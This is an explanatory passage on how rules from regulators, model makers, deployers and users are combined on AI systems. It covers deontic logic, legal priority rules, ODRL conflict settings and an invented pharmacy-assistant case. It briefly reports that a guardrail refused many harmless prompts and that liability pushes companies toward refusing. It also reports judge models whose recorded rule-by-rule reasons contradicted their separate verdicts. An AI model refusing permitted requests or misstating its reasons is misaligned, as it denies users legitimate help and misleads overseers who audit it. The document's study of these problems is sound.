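# Machine-readable policy languages and configurable guardrails for combining rules on an AI system

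## Who adds rules to an AI system, and when two rules conflict

A company's public chatbot or software agent is subject to rules from several parties. Lawmakers and regulators limit what it may do. The company that trained the underlying language model and the business that built the product add their own limits, and the user can often change a few settings. All the rules that apply to a system at the same time form its *rule stack*.

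Most of these rules start as ordinary prose in a statute, a contract or a company handbook, and somebody has to turn them into a form that a machine can apply. One way is to write them in a *policy language*, a formal language whose rules a program can apply and sometimes analyse. Another is to use a *guardrail*, a check outside the model that can block or change an input, an output or an action. A guardrail is configurable if the business that uses it can set its rules without retraining anything. Many products use neither and instruct the model in plain English. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) surveys these methods and finds that their designers tend to build them for one policy at a time, although a real application has to comply with several.

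Rules often cause problems in combination. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) extends this point to the whole supply chain, where harm can come from how the choices of developers, suppliers and integrators interact, even when no single choice is at fault. An organisation that deploys such a system typically does not know what the others assumed, which risks they found or how their safeguards work.

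### Parties and layers

A *party* is whoever imposes a rule: a state, a local authority, the *model maker* that trains the base model, the *deployer* that builds a product on it, or the user. (OpenAI's word for the deployer is "developer", Anthropic's is "operator".) A *layer* is the technical place where a rule acts. There are five main ones:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, where a rule exists only as a learned habit;
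- a prompt, the text that the model reads before or during a conversation, including the standing instructions known as a system prompt;
- a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed;
- a guardrail framework, software around the model that runs the checks and can steer the conversation;
- a tool gateway, a checkpoint that an agent's actions have to pass, such as sending an email or changing a record.

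A rule from one national government can appear in almost any layer, so each party does not have a layer to itself.

A rule may be trained into a model's weights. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country named. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one, even among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that one such model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Neither result proves that a law caused the refusals. Liu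 and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the effects of the system's different layers, and they make no causal claim about regulation.

A rule may also sit in a filter. In January 2026, the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after a backlash that included bans and warnings by some governments, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. The German broadcaster DW quoted the company's statement, which announced a block on generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The block almost certainly acts outside the model's weights, since it depends on the user's location and the same model serves every country.

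A government's rule may also reach an AI system through a customer's instructions. A US executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office that implements the order, lists the layers agencies may ask a vendor about: training, system prompts, moderation filters, instructions that the customer can add to the vendor's own, and any classifiers, prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller added. Agencies may also ask about changes made to comply with another government's rules. The government is both lawmaker and customer here, so its rule can end up in an agency's own prompt.

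According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), commercial providers often bundle the bare model with safety filters, moderation and system prompts, and sell the whole package as a "model."

How far a rule reaches depends on the layer it is added to. A restriction in the provider's serving software applies only to that provider's service, as Liu and colleagues point out, while a restriction in the weights is carried in every copy. At any layer, the rule is rarely in the words of the party that set it. Baracaldo excludes laws such as the EU's data protection regulation from her definition of an enforceable policy because people first have to break them down into smaller requirements. Companies do that work, and Liu and colleagues argue that liability pushes them to err on the side of refusing, since leaving forbidden content available is a compliance risk. A refusal "for legal reasons"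 may therefore reflect a company's caution as much as the law.

### Conflicts, gaps and records

Two rules *conflict* when some possible case triggers both and they cannot both be followed. In Baracaldo's example, one rule bars an agent from sending emails and another requires it to message an emergency contact when a user is in danger of self-harm. The two rules can operate together for years without a problem, because only a rare case triggers both. Laws can conflict in the same way. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, complained about laws that require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. These laws conflict in the strict sense only if no method of verification satisfies both demands.

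A *gap* is a possible case that no rule covers. The EU's AI Act regulates a system and its provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets this to mean that when an agent chains together several providers' systems, the chain has no provider and the Act requires no assessment of the combination. In a gap or a conflict, whoever applies the rules has to use some judgement of their own, which is called *discretion*.

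A *priority rule* determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, for example, federal law overrides conflicting state law. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes the same approach for AI agents, with four levels of rules in which the higher level prevails. Parties can also dispute the priority rule itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state AI laws, and that the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to do so.

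A *static check* analyses the rules before the system runs. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes a design for financial firms that includes one. It maps the firm's rules onto the laws of each jurisdiction, checks restricted parts of them for conflicts and passes the exceptions to accountable people.

An *audit record* stores which rule or layer of the system acted on a request. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows why recording the layer matters. Adding a filter called Jev in front of a language model raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 3 to 27 out of 250. A user would see all 27 as refusals by "the AI", but the counts for each layer show that the filter blocked 24 and the model declined 3.

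*Attribution* names the party whose rule caused a refusal or restriction. One error message in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) attributes a block to "Azure OpenAI's content management policy", which identifies a company's policy but no particular rule within it. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises more for its own products, such as ChatGPT: where legal requirements lead it to omit content, each response will indicate what type of information is missing and why.

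### A pharmacy assistant with four rules

An invented example puts all of this in one place. A pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions from the public, under four rules:

- **R1** (national law): do not state a dose of a prescription medicine to an unverified person.
- **R2** (regional health authority): when someone reports an overdose, state the maximum safe dose and the number of the poison line.
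- **R3** (company): do not discuss medicines that the chain does not sell.
- **R4** (user setting): give short answers without warnings.

An unverified caller asks about a prescription medicine that the chain does not sell. The table shows how the rules apply to three possible requests.

| Request | R1, national law | R2, regional authority | R3, company | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "My father took twelve tablets" | forbids stating a dose | requires the maximum safe dose and the poison line | forbids discussing the medicine | R1 and R3 conflict with R2 |
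| B: "What is it for?" | does not apply | does not apply | forbids an answer | R3 alone causes the refusal |
| C: "What is the usual dose?" | forbids an answer | does not apply | forbids an answer | R1 and R3 would each cause the refusal |

The table simplifies Request A. The assistant can give the number of the poison line without stating a dose or, on a sensible reading, discussing the medicine. The conflict is over the other half of R2, the maximum safe dose. But first, something has to recognise the call as a report of an overdose. The caller never says "overdose", and whether twelve tablets are too many depends on the medicine.

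An obvious priority rule doesn't resolve the conflict either. If national law always outranks a regional rule, the caller does not hear the maximum safe dose. If the more specific rule wins, R2 seems the better candidate, but neither rule is strictly narrower than the other, because R2 also covers verified callers and medicines sold without a prescription. Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, gives such principles an exact form. R4 affects only the form of an answer, but it could cause harm in A if the assistant treated the poison line as a warning and left it out.

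The caller gets a refusal in both B and C, but if the chain started to sell the medicine, only B would then get an answer. C is an *overdetermined refusal*, one that two or more rules would each have caused alone. Naming only R1 or only R3 as the cause would mislead anyone who wanted the refusal lifted.

### Three claims about explicit rules

The first possible benefit of writing R1 to R4 in an explicit, machine-readable form is that **explicit encoding makes conflicts detectable**. Access control, the branch of computer security that decides who may open which file, offers a precedent. Its policies have well-defined grammars, and Baracaldo describes a long line of work that uses them to find conflicts. Most frameworks for generative AI, she finds, instead pick the policy whose text is most similar to the user's request. For the pharmacy, a static check that produced request A from the rules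 alone, before anyone had called, would support the claim. Finding conflicts in real rule sets that the people who wrote them had missed would support it more strongly. It would count against the claim if the check missed A because nobody had encoded the fact that a maximum safe dose is a dose, or if the conflict involved a behavior the model learned in training that nobody had encoded. If a careful reader, human or machine, found the same conflicts in the prose rules, the encoding would have added little.

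*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models, which are language models that decide whether a conversation breaks a rule. The test used 500 scenarios and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, and each judge was asked about all 57 rules together and about each rule separately. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and were almost always more lenient when the other rules were present. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

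The share of scenarios in which the overall verdict disagreed with the separate ones rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of that rise could come from errors adding up across the separate calls. A judge that wrongly flagged each rule in 1% of calls, independently, would flag at least one of 57 rules in about 44% of harmless conversations. This accumulation does not affect the shifts on individual rules, which are more worrying for a rule stack because adding R3 might change how a model reads R1 even where the two do not conflict. But all 57 rules came from one company's document, so the experiment does not show how models handle rules from rival authorities.

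The other hoped-for benefit of explicit encoding is that **it makes decisions auditable**. A good record for the pharmacy would name the priority rule that decided between R1 and R2 for request A, R3 for B, and both R1 and R3 for C. Records that let an outsider reconstruct this would support the claim, while records that name only the layer or the first matching rule, or that misstate why the system acted, would count against it. Misstated reasons can be easy to miss. When Liao and colleagues made the judges write a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, the rule verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the overall one, so the records would have looked sound. But the same judges contradicted those rule verdicts when they were given the rules one at a time. Requiring the rule-by-rule verdicts reduced this inconsistency in three of the six models and increased it in two.

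A sceptic can accept both benefits and still hold that **explicit encoding only moves the value choices elsewhere**. Someone has to decide whether R1 or R2 prevails, what counts as an overdose, and how sure a classifier must be before it blocks a call. The priority rule in a US Congress proposal for "floor preemption" has this problem. State AI laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this leaves open who decides what is "more protective". The dispute between R1, which keeps doses from strangers, and R2, which may save the caller's father, is over exactly that question. OpenAI, whose Model Spec ranks instructions from the company, developers and users, accepts in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a more intelligent model would still not know which ethical trade-offs to make.

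The sceptic's case is stronger if two teams encode the same four rules correctly and their systems treat request A differently. Choices made within the technical repair also support it. Liao and colleagues trained one judge so that its verdict on the full set of rules would match its verdicts on the separate rules. They describe training in the opposite direction as equally valid, although one direction makes the judge stricter and the other makes it more lenient. But the word "only" makes the sceptic's claim a strong one. It fails if explicit rules leave fewer cases to discretion, or if a choice that a model used to make unobserved during a call passes to a named official who has to defend it. Liao and colleagues offer a little evidence that explicit rules can leave fewer cases to discretion, since an automated procedure that rewrote the rules without changing the judge also reduced the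 inconsistency.

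## Deontic logic and ranked systems of norms

A reader can see that R1 and R2 clash on request A, but a program can detect the clash only if someone has defined what "must" and "must not" mean and what follows from them. Deontic logic is the oldest attempt to do this. According to the preface to Hilpinen's *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981), some fourteenth-century philosophers studied the similarity between "obligatory" and "necessary". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright revived the idea in a 1951 paper that began the modern field.

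### Ideal worlds

The textbook system, *standard deontic logic*, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Some of them are ideal, or "acceptable": everything that ought to be so in our world is so there. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement. O p is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds. With ¬ for "not", two definitions give the other kinds of norm:

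- p is forbidden when O ¬p is true, so that p holds in no acceptable world;
- p is permitted when O ¬p is false, so that p holds in at least one.

Let d stand for "the assistant states a dose". Where R1 applies, it becomes O ¬d, which means that the assistant states no dose in any acceptable world. The real assistant might still state one, because an obligation can be broken and still hold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) includes the axiom O p → ¬O ¬p, which means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Von Wright called this Bentham's Law after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had treated it as a law of his "Logic of the Will". In possible-worlds terms, the axiom requires that at least one acceptable world exist. If O p and O ¬p were both true, p would be both true and false in that world.

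### One conflict makes everything obligatory

Let m stand for "the assistant states the maximum safe dose". In request A, the rules then lead to a contradiction in five steps:

1. R1 gives O ¬d.
2. R2 gives O m.
3. A maximum safe dose is a dose, so m entails d.
4. By *inheritance*, whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory, so O m gives O d.
5. The consistency axiom turns O d into ¬O ¬d, which contradicts step 1.

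Standard deontic logic therefore cannot describe request A. In this logic, "the assistant must state a dose and must not" is a contradiction, just like "it is raining and it is not raining", even though someone could actually make request A.

The obvious repair is to delete the axiom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is not enough if the logic keeps inheritance and *aggregation*, the principle that if p and q are each obligatory, then doing both is obligatory too. Starting from O d and O ¬d:

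1. Aggregation gives O (d and ¬d).
2. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so "d and ¬d" entails q, whatever q may be.
3. Inheritance gives O q.

Here q could be "the assistant reads the caller's medical file aloud". Two conflicting obligations about a single dose make that obligatory, and its opposite too. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. In terms of possible worlds, the conflict leaves no acceptable world, so every statement is vacuously true in all acceptable worlds.

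Logicians have tried to block the explosion at each step. Some drop aggregation, so that two conflicting duties do not combine into a single impossible one. Others weaken inheritance, which already had critics because it leads from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail the letter or burn it". *Paraconsistent* logics give up the principle that a contradiction entails everything.

Each repair can block too many inferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has promised one friend that he will meet Jones and another that he won't. He also ought to visit Tom, and to give Tom a letter if he visits. Under any of the three repairs, it no longer follows that he ought to give Tom the letter, although Tom has nothing to do with the conflicting promises. More recent *adaptive* logics are designed to avoid this by suspending a principle only for the obligations that conflict.

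### Rules with triggers

R1 and R2 are conditional: each has a trigger and a demand. Written as pairs, the rules that matter for request A are:

- R1: (the caller is unverified and the medicine needs a prescription; state no dose)
- R2: (someone reports an overdose; state the maximum safe dose and the poison line)
- R3: (the chain does not sell the medicine; do not discuss it)

R1 does not apply when a verified caller reports an overdose, and R2 does not apply when an unverified caller asks for the usual dose. The rules conflict only when both apply, which happens when an unverified caller asks about a prescription medicine and reports an overdose.

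The four facts in the triggers can each be true or false, which makes sixteen possible situations. R2 conflicts with R1 in two of them and with R3 in four. Request A is the only situation in both groups, so five of the sixteen contain a conflict. A program can find these conflicts before anyone calls, and the case for explicit rules depends on this static check. Listing every situation soon becomes impractical, since thirty facts would give over a billion, but a program can instead search for one situation in which two rules' triggers hold and their demands conflict.

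The result also depends on facts that are not in the rules. The count of five assumes that a maximum safe dose is a dose and that stating a dose of a medicine counts as discussing the medicine. If nobody encodes the first assumption, the program finds no conflict and the rules pass the check.

This way of examining rules owes much to the Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. Their 1971 book *Normative Systems* treats a body of law as a map from possible cases to what the law requires in each. A conflict is a case with incompatible answers, and a gap is a case with none. Their *Sobre el concepto de orden jurídico* starts from the jurist Hans Kelsen's remark that law is a set of norms with the unity of a system, and that nobody can grasp its nature from a single norm. The same holds for a rule stack, where R1 and R2 are each sensible alone and conflict only when combined.

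Standard deontic logic handles triggers badly, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with an example. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, but each of the obvious translations into standard deontic logic either produces a contradiction or makes one sentence follow from another. The problem comes from the third sentence, which states a duty that applies only when another duty has been broken. Rule stacks contain many such fallback duties, for example "if the assistant does state a dose, log the call".

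### Input/output logic

Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, begin by giving up the idea that norms are true or false. People can obey a norm, break it or criticise it, but it describes nothing. A norm is just a pair like the ones above, and a set of norms G works as a device that takes facts in and gives demands out. In its simplest version:

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

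Cn(X) means everything that follows from X. The calculation starts with the facts A and everything that follows from them. It then collects the requirements of every rule whose trigger is met and derives what those requirements imply. Logic is only a "secretarial assistant" to the rules, in Makinson and van der Torre's phrase, and is not used to choose them.

Fallback duties like the one in Chisholm's story are also a problem for input/output logic, which handles them with an added consistency check. When the output clashes with the facts, the method uses the largest sets of rules that can operate together without a clash. The same check works for rules that clash with each other. Leaving R4 aside, request A yields two such sets, R1 with R3 and R2 alone. Makinson and van der Torre leave open what to do next. A user of the logic can be cautious and keep only what both sets require, be bold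 and accept everything that either requires, or pick one of the sets. The bold option here would require both stating a dose and not stating one.

Under the cautious option, what the assistant must do for request A depends on whether R2 is written as one rule or two. If R2 is a single rule, the two sets jointly require only that the assistant either avoid the subject or give both the dose and the number of the poison line. If R2 is split into R2a (state the maximum safe dose) and R2b (give the number of the poison line), the largest consistent sets become R1, R3 and R2b on one side and R2a and R2b on the other. Both contain R2b, so the cautious option now requires the assistant to give the number, even though what the regional authority wants has not changed.

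The same effect appears in Makinson and van der Torre's example of a cottage. The cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Splitting the first rule into separate bans on fences and dogs changes which duties remain once there is a dog. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this sensitivity to wording is a virtue or a vice. One could automatically split every rule into its smallest parts, but they think this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Splitting R2 is probably still right for the pharmacy, since the rule's two halves can sensibly be followed separately. A rule that required a dose together with a warning would be dangerous to split.

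Their approach also helps with gaps. Standard deontic logic defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so it treats any act the rules don't address as permitted and can't represent the gap. Von Wright later doubted that permission is only the absence of a prohibition. Makinson and van der Torre separate *negative* permission, where no rule forbids an act, from *positive* permission, which is based on an explicit grant. If a verified customer asks which of two painkillers the chain sells is better for a headache, none of the four rules forbids an answer, but no party has authorised one either. A record that shows only "permitted" doesn't distinguish this case from one where a party has authorised the answer.

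### Ranking the rules

Someone has to choose between the consistent sets, and the standard way to choose in advance is to rank the rules. In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) show how a *partial ordering*, which may rank some pairs of rules and leave others unranked, can resolve contradictions hidden in a code of laws.

The same ranking helps with repeal. Suppose the national parliament wants to abolish the ban on stating a maximum safe dose. The ban follows from R1 together with a definition that counts a maximum safe dose as a dose, so parliament could remove either the rule or the definition. An ordering that ranks one above the other determines which to remove. For finite codes that contain a contradiction, Alchourrón and Makinson prove that removing a consequence in this way and selecting among the resulting codes is as powerful as resolving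 the contradiction directly, and in both cases the ordering comes from outside the logic.

A hierarchy of authorities seems to provide a ready-made ordering of norms. Moreso (2013), in *Consistencia mediante jerarquía*, even argues that a legal system must be consistent if its highest norms are consistent and always prevail over lower ones. If two lower norms contradicted each other, they would entail every norm, including some that contradict the constitution. The constitution excludes those, so the contradictory pair could never have belonged to the system. This argument relies on explosion, the inference of anything from a contradiction, which conflict-tolerant logics are designed to prevent. It also does not help someone decide which of two conflicting company rules to ignore.

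Defeasible deontic logic uses the ranking of norms in drawing conclusions. A *defeasible* conclusion is one that new information can overturn. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person ought to meet a friend for lunch but also ought to rush a choking child to hospital. The lunch is a real obligation, but the emergency overrides it. Much of this work uses *default rules* of the form "if the trigger holds, and nothing known contradicts the conclusion, draw the conclusion". If a program applies R1 to request A first, the ban on doses blocks R2. If it applies R2 first, the duty to state the dose blocks R1. Both results are coherent, so the program needs a priority between the rules to get only one. The same choice arises in input/output logic, and Makinson and van der Torre prove that input/output logic and default reasoning are closely related.

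### Three legal priority rules for request A

Lawyers have three traditional principles for ranking conflicting norms. They often use the Latin names, *lex superior* (the higher norm beats the lower), *lex specialis* (the specific beats the general) and *lex posterior* (the later beats the earlier). Applied to the dose in request A, they give:

| Priority rule | What it compares | Result for the dose |
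|---|---|---|
| Higher beats lower | rank of the authority | R1 wins and the caller hears no dose |
| Specific beats general | scope of the rules | R2 wins if one compares the acts; no winner if one compares the triggers |
| Later beats earlier | date of the rules | whichever rule is newer wins |

Rank favours the national law. It also puts R2 above the company's R3, so the poison line is safe in any case.

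Applying specificity requires deciding what to compare. R1 forbids stating any dose and R2 requires stating one particular kind, so R2 covers the narrower act, although the two rules' triggers only overlap. Most people would probably consider R2, as an emergency rule, more specific here and give it priority. The law's two most familiar priority rules then give opposite answers about whether the caller is told the maximum safe dose.

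Dates are not a satisfying way to break the tie. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) uses dates to track what one speaker wants as their instructions change. For example, if your sister said weeks ago "do not help me cook" and now says "help me cook these vegetables", you should help with the vegetables.

Olson and colleagues call the preference for specific norms a "red herring". They have in mind pairs such as "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning". The narrower prohibition seems to win, but there was never a conflict, because you can cook something else. This is a useful warning against counting too many conflicts. It does not dispose of request A, however, where the prohibition covers the wider act and the obligation the narrower one. The assistant cannot state the maximum safe dose without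 stating a dose. The calculus treats such a pair as a true conflict and decides it by date:

- If R2 is newer, it makes an exception to R1. The assistant states the maximum safe dose, and all other doses remain forbidden.
- If R1 is newer, it cancels the duty to state the maximum safe dose wherever the two rules overlap.

So if the national parliament re-enacted R1 without changing a word, the exception for overdoses would disappear. An old legal maxim holds instead that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. Both positions are reasonable in their own setting. A sister who says "do not cook" has probably changed her mind about the vegetables too, while a parliament revising a medicines act may not know that the regional rule exists. Olson and colleagues build the preference for the newer norm into their inference rules, each of which has a clause that blocks the inference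 when a contrary statement has come later, though they present the preference as a consequence of their logic. They do not rank authorities, and they leave to future work the merging of norms from different institutions, which is the problem a rule stack has to solve.

### Who ranks the priority rules

Since the priority rules conflict, somebody has to rank them too. Within one country, the courts and the constitution largely do this, and they usually favor the higher-ranking norm. Even then, whether R1 or R2 prevails may depend on constitutional law. If the constitution gives regions exclusive power over emergency care, the national law may not be the higher norm in an overdose.

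No court has decided whether a company's rule outranks a user's setting, or which country's law takes priority when a chatbot serves two countries. Some policy languages provide a way to resolve such conflicts. In Cedar, which controls what software may do, a prohibition overrides any permission, while ODRL, a web standard, lets a policy specify its own conflict rule. Otherwise, whoever configures the system decides the order. At the pharmacy chain, this could easily be an engineer who has to enter a value because the field requires one.

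Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, want software to detect conflicts between rules and notify legislators, who can then change the law. In their example, a building has a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, and one rule requires people to leave while another requires them to stay. The situation is logically possible, but anyone in it has to break one of the rules. They therefore reject standard deontic logic, which treats the pair of rules as a contradiction. They also object to most conflict-tolerant logics, which treat a conflict as just another consistent formula and don't mark it as a problem.

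Their scheme is written in RDF, the standard format for linking data on the web, so that a program can check rules against public data. In this scheme, two norms conflict when both hold and complying with one means violating the other. This covers a case from Kelsen in which one rule requires payment in cash and another requires payment by card. Kelsen called it a *partial conflict*, since both rules require the customer to pay and differ only in the means. The definition also covers an act that one norm permits and another prohibits. That conflict runs in only one direction, because a person can obey the prohibition without violating the permission.

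Facts about the world can also create conflicts between rules. Robaldo and Pozzato imagine a parking meter that accepts only cash. If the government then banned cash payments, a driver who parked there could not obey both the parking rule and the ban. Similarly, if the pharmacy's telephone line cannot verify callers, every caller is unverified and R1 applies to every question about a prescription dose. Whoever buys the telephone system therefore affects how often R1 and R2 conflict.

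Robaldo and Pozzato deliberately put all these conflicts in one category. That is enough to alert a legislator, but the assistant needs the finer distinction because it can still give the number of the poison line. Notifying the legislature also takes longer than a phone call, so the assistant has to answer under the current law, and a reply that leaves out the dose counts as an answer.

### What the logic can settle

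Request A is a good example for sceptics of explicit rules. Every method so far ends in a tie between two consistent sets of rules, two results from the default rules, or two priority rules that disagree. Somebody has to supply an ordering to break the tie. No theorem establishes whether protecting strangers from misusing a prescription medicine matters more than telling a worried son or daughter the maximum safe dose.

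The choice of logic also decides some outcomes. A team that adopts the calculus of Olson and colleagues has decided, perhaps without noticing, that newer rules win. If it instead adopts input/output logic with the cautious option, the poison line may depend on whether R2 is one rule or two. Teams using these two logics could encode the same four rules correctly and still give the caller different answers. These choices are harder to spot than a ranking of R1 and R2 because they look like technical details.

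Still, finding and recording the choice is already very useful. In eleven of the sixteen situations the rules do not conflict, so nobody has to weigh one against another. For the other five, the chain can ask a medical director or the regulator before the first call comes in, and can then give every caller in the same situation the same answer. A language model that simply reads the four rules as prose has to make the choice during the call, possibly differently each time.

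I find this reply convincing for request A, provided the record contains more than the logic requires. An entry such as "R2 above R1" is enough for the calculation, but a caller's family or a court would also want to know who ranked the rules, on what authority and why. The chain has to store those details separately.

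## ODRL, a web standard in which a policy states its own conflict rule

A policy written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) can include its own priority rule. ODRL began as a way to state what people may do with digital files such as films and songs. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) sets out the current version, which is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard and covers any kind of asset, from a dataset to a physical object.

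An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties. Each of these rules concerns an action, such as "print", and usually an asset. A rule can name its *assigner*, the party that issues it, and can have *constraints*, which are conditions with a left operand, an operator and a right operand. For example, the constraint "dateTime, less than, 1 January 2018" makes a rule apply only before 2018.

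Actions form a hierarchy, so permission to use a document includes permission to print it. People in a field can add their own terms in a *profile*. A pharmacy profile might place "stateDose" under "discuss", and "stateMaximumSafeDose" under "stateDose". A program needs that last link to detect the clash between R1 and R2.

### R1 and R3 under each conflict setting

R1 and R3 are both prohibitions, so neither can conflict with the other. Suppose the chain also gives the assistant a general permission to discuss medicines. In shortened ODRL, with plain names in place of web identifiers, the combined policy is:

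```json
{
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "permission": [
    { "assigner": "pharmacyChain",
      "action": "discuss", "target": "allMedicines" }
  ],
  "prohibition": [
    { "assigner": "nationalParliament",
      "action": "stateDose", "target": "prescriptionMedicines",
      "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "callerStatus",
                       "operator": "eq",
                       "rightOperand": "unverified" }] },
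    { "assigner": "pharmacyChain",
      "action": "discuss", "target": "medicinesNotSold" }
  ]
}
```

The first prohibition is R1 and the second is R3. The "conflict" property at the top has three standard values, which give different results for requests B and C:

| Value | Effect | B: "What is it for?" | C: "What is the usual dose?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| perm | permissions override prohibitions | the assistant may answer | the assistant may answer |
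| prohibit | prohibitions override permissions | R3 forbids an answer | R1 and R3 forbid an answer |
| invalid | a conflict voids the whole policy | no rule is left | no rule is left |

The default is "invalid". In licensing this is a cautious choice, since someone without a valid licence usually may not use the file. For the pharmacy it is riskier, because voiding the policy also removes R1. In *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, a paper for a W3C workshop in July 2026, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth point out that ODRL has no way to state whether an act is allowed when no rule permits or prohibits it. What the assistant does next therefore depends on the software. A program that allows such acts would let the assistant state the dose, while one that forbids them would stop it from discussing any medicine.

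Parties may also choose different conflict values. An ODRL policy that inherits another policy's rules also inherits its conflict value. If the national policy has "prohibit", the chain's policy has "perm" and any of their rules conflict, the entire merged policy is void. A draft of the standard still listed this case as a point to clarify (W3C, 2016). The chain therefore cannot use "perm" to overrule R1, but it can void R1 along with every other rule in the merged machine-readable policy. The law itself still applies, and W3C's best-practice guide warns that an ODRL version of a regulation cannot replace the regulation in court.

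The three values rank permissions against prohibitions regardless of who issued them, how specific they are or when they took effect. A profile may define further values, such as "higher authority wins" in a pharmacy profile. However, a program that does not recognise the profile must stop processing the policy.

Request A falls outside this scheme because R2 is a duty, which ODRL can express, but "perm" and "prohibit" do not settle a clash between a duty and a prohibition. Bonatti and colleagues describe a related problem in which a customer must pay €2 before playing a song. The seller's policy requires the payment, while the bank's policy governs whether it may go through, and ODRL gives no guidance on how the two policies interact. As a temporary solution, they treat any act that fulfils a duty as complying with the policy that contains the duty. If R1 and R2 were in one policy, stating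 the maximum safe dose would fulfil R2 and so comply with the policy despite R1, which would decide request A in the regional authority's favour.

ODRL can use the assigner property to show who issued a rule, but inheritance can put the wrong name there. When a parent policy names one assigner for all its rules, the merge also copies that name to the inheriting policy's rules. If the chain left its own name off R3 and inherited from the national policy, R3 would appear to come from the national parliament. ODRL also lacks a settled format for recording decisions. In November 2025, Fornara wrote that W3C's ODRL group was still discussing how to formalise an evaluation report.

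### Testing constraints as sets

Before a program can apply a conflict setting, it has to work out whether two rules ever apply to the same case. ODRL makes this difficult because it leaves the meaning of many terms to outside sources. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) defines the operator "isA" to mean that a value is an instance of the right operand, but it doesn't specify which values are instances of which others, so a program without that information can only treat "France" and "Europe" as two different strings.

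Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026), in *Denotational Semantics for ODRL*, supply the missing knowledge from a *knowledge base*. This is a finite list of concepts that also records which concepts fall under which others and which ones exclude each other. Their method maps each constraint to its *denotation*, the set of concepts that satisfy it. If a constraint's value corresponds to the concept g, then:

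- "eq g" maps to g alone;
- "isA g" maps to g and everything under it;
- "isNoneOf g" maps to every concept except those.

If the knowledge base has no concept for the value, the set is indeterminate. To compare two constraints on the same operand, the method intersects their sets:

- **Conflict**: the sets have nothing in common.
- **Compatible**: they share at least one concept.
- **Unknown**: at least one set is indeterminate, and neither is known to be empty.

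These labels are easy to misread because they describe constraints, not whole rules. *Conflict* means that no single case can satisfy both constraints. If one constraint belongs to a permission and the other to a prohibition, the two rules therefore never apply together and cannot clash. They may clash when the label is *compatible*, since some case may trigger both. Mustafa and colleagues compare only constraints and leave detecting conflicts between whole rules to future work.

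The main example is a Bavarian library that lets people in Europe use its German-language manuscripts for non-commercial purposes. A French archive requests access from France, in French, for scientific research. The location condition is *Compatible* because France is in Europe, but the language condition is a *Conflict*. All the conditions must hold, so this one *Conflict* blocks the request, and the analysis identifies language as the obstacle.

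The purpose is *Unknown* because the vocabulary lists scientific research under research and development without classing it as commercial or non-commercial. Strictly, the definition above gives *Conflict*, since both terms are in the vocabulary and no listed concept falls under both. *Unknown* follows from a more cautious reading, in which a missing link does not prove that the terms are incompatible. The difference matters for a safety rule because someone writing a prohibition would take *Conflict* to mean that it never applies to the case.

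Organisations often use different knowledge bases, so Mustafa and colleagues also define an *alignment*, a mapping from the concepts of one to those of another. It must send different concepts to different concepts, preserve which concepts fall under which, and keep mutually exclusive concepts exclusive. If it maps a term that appears in a rule, it must also map everything under that term. They then claim two guarantees:

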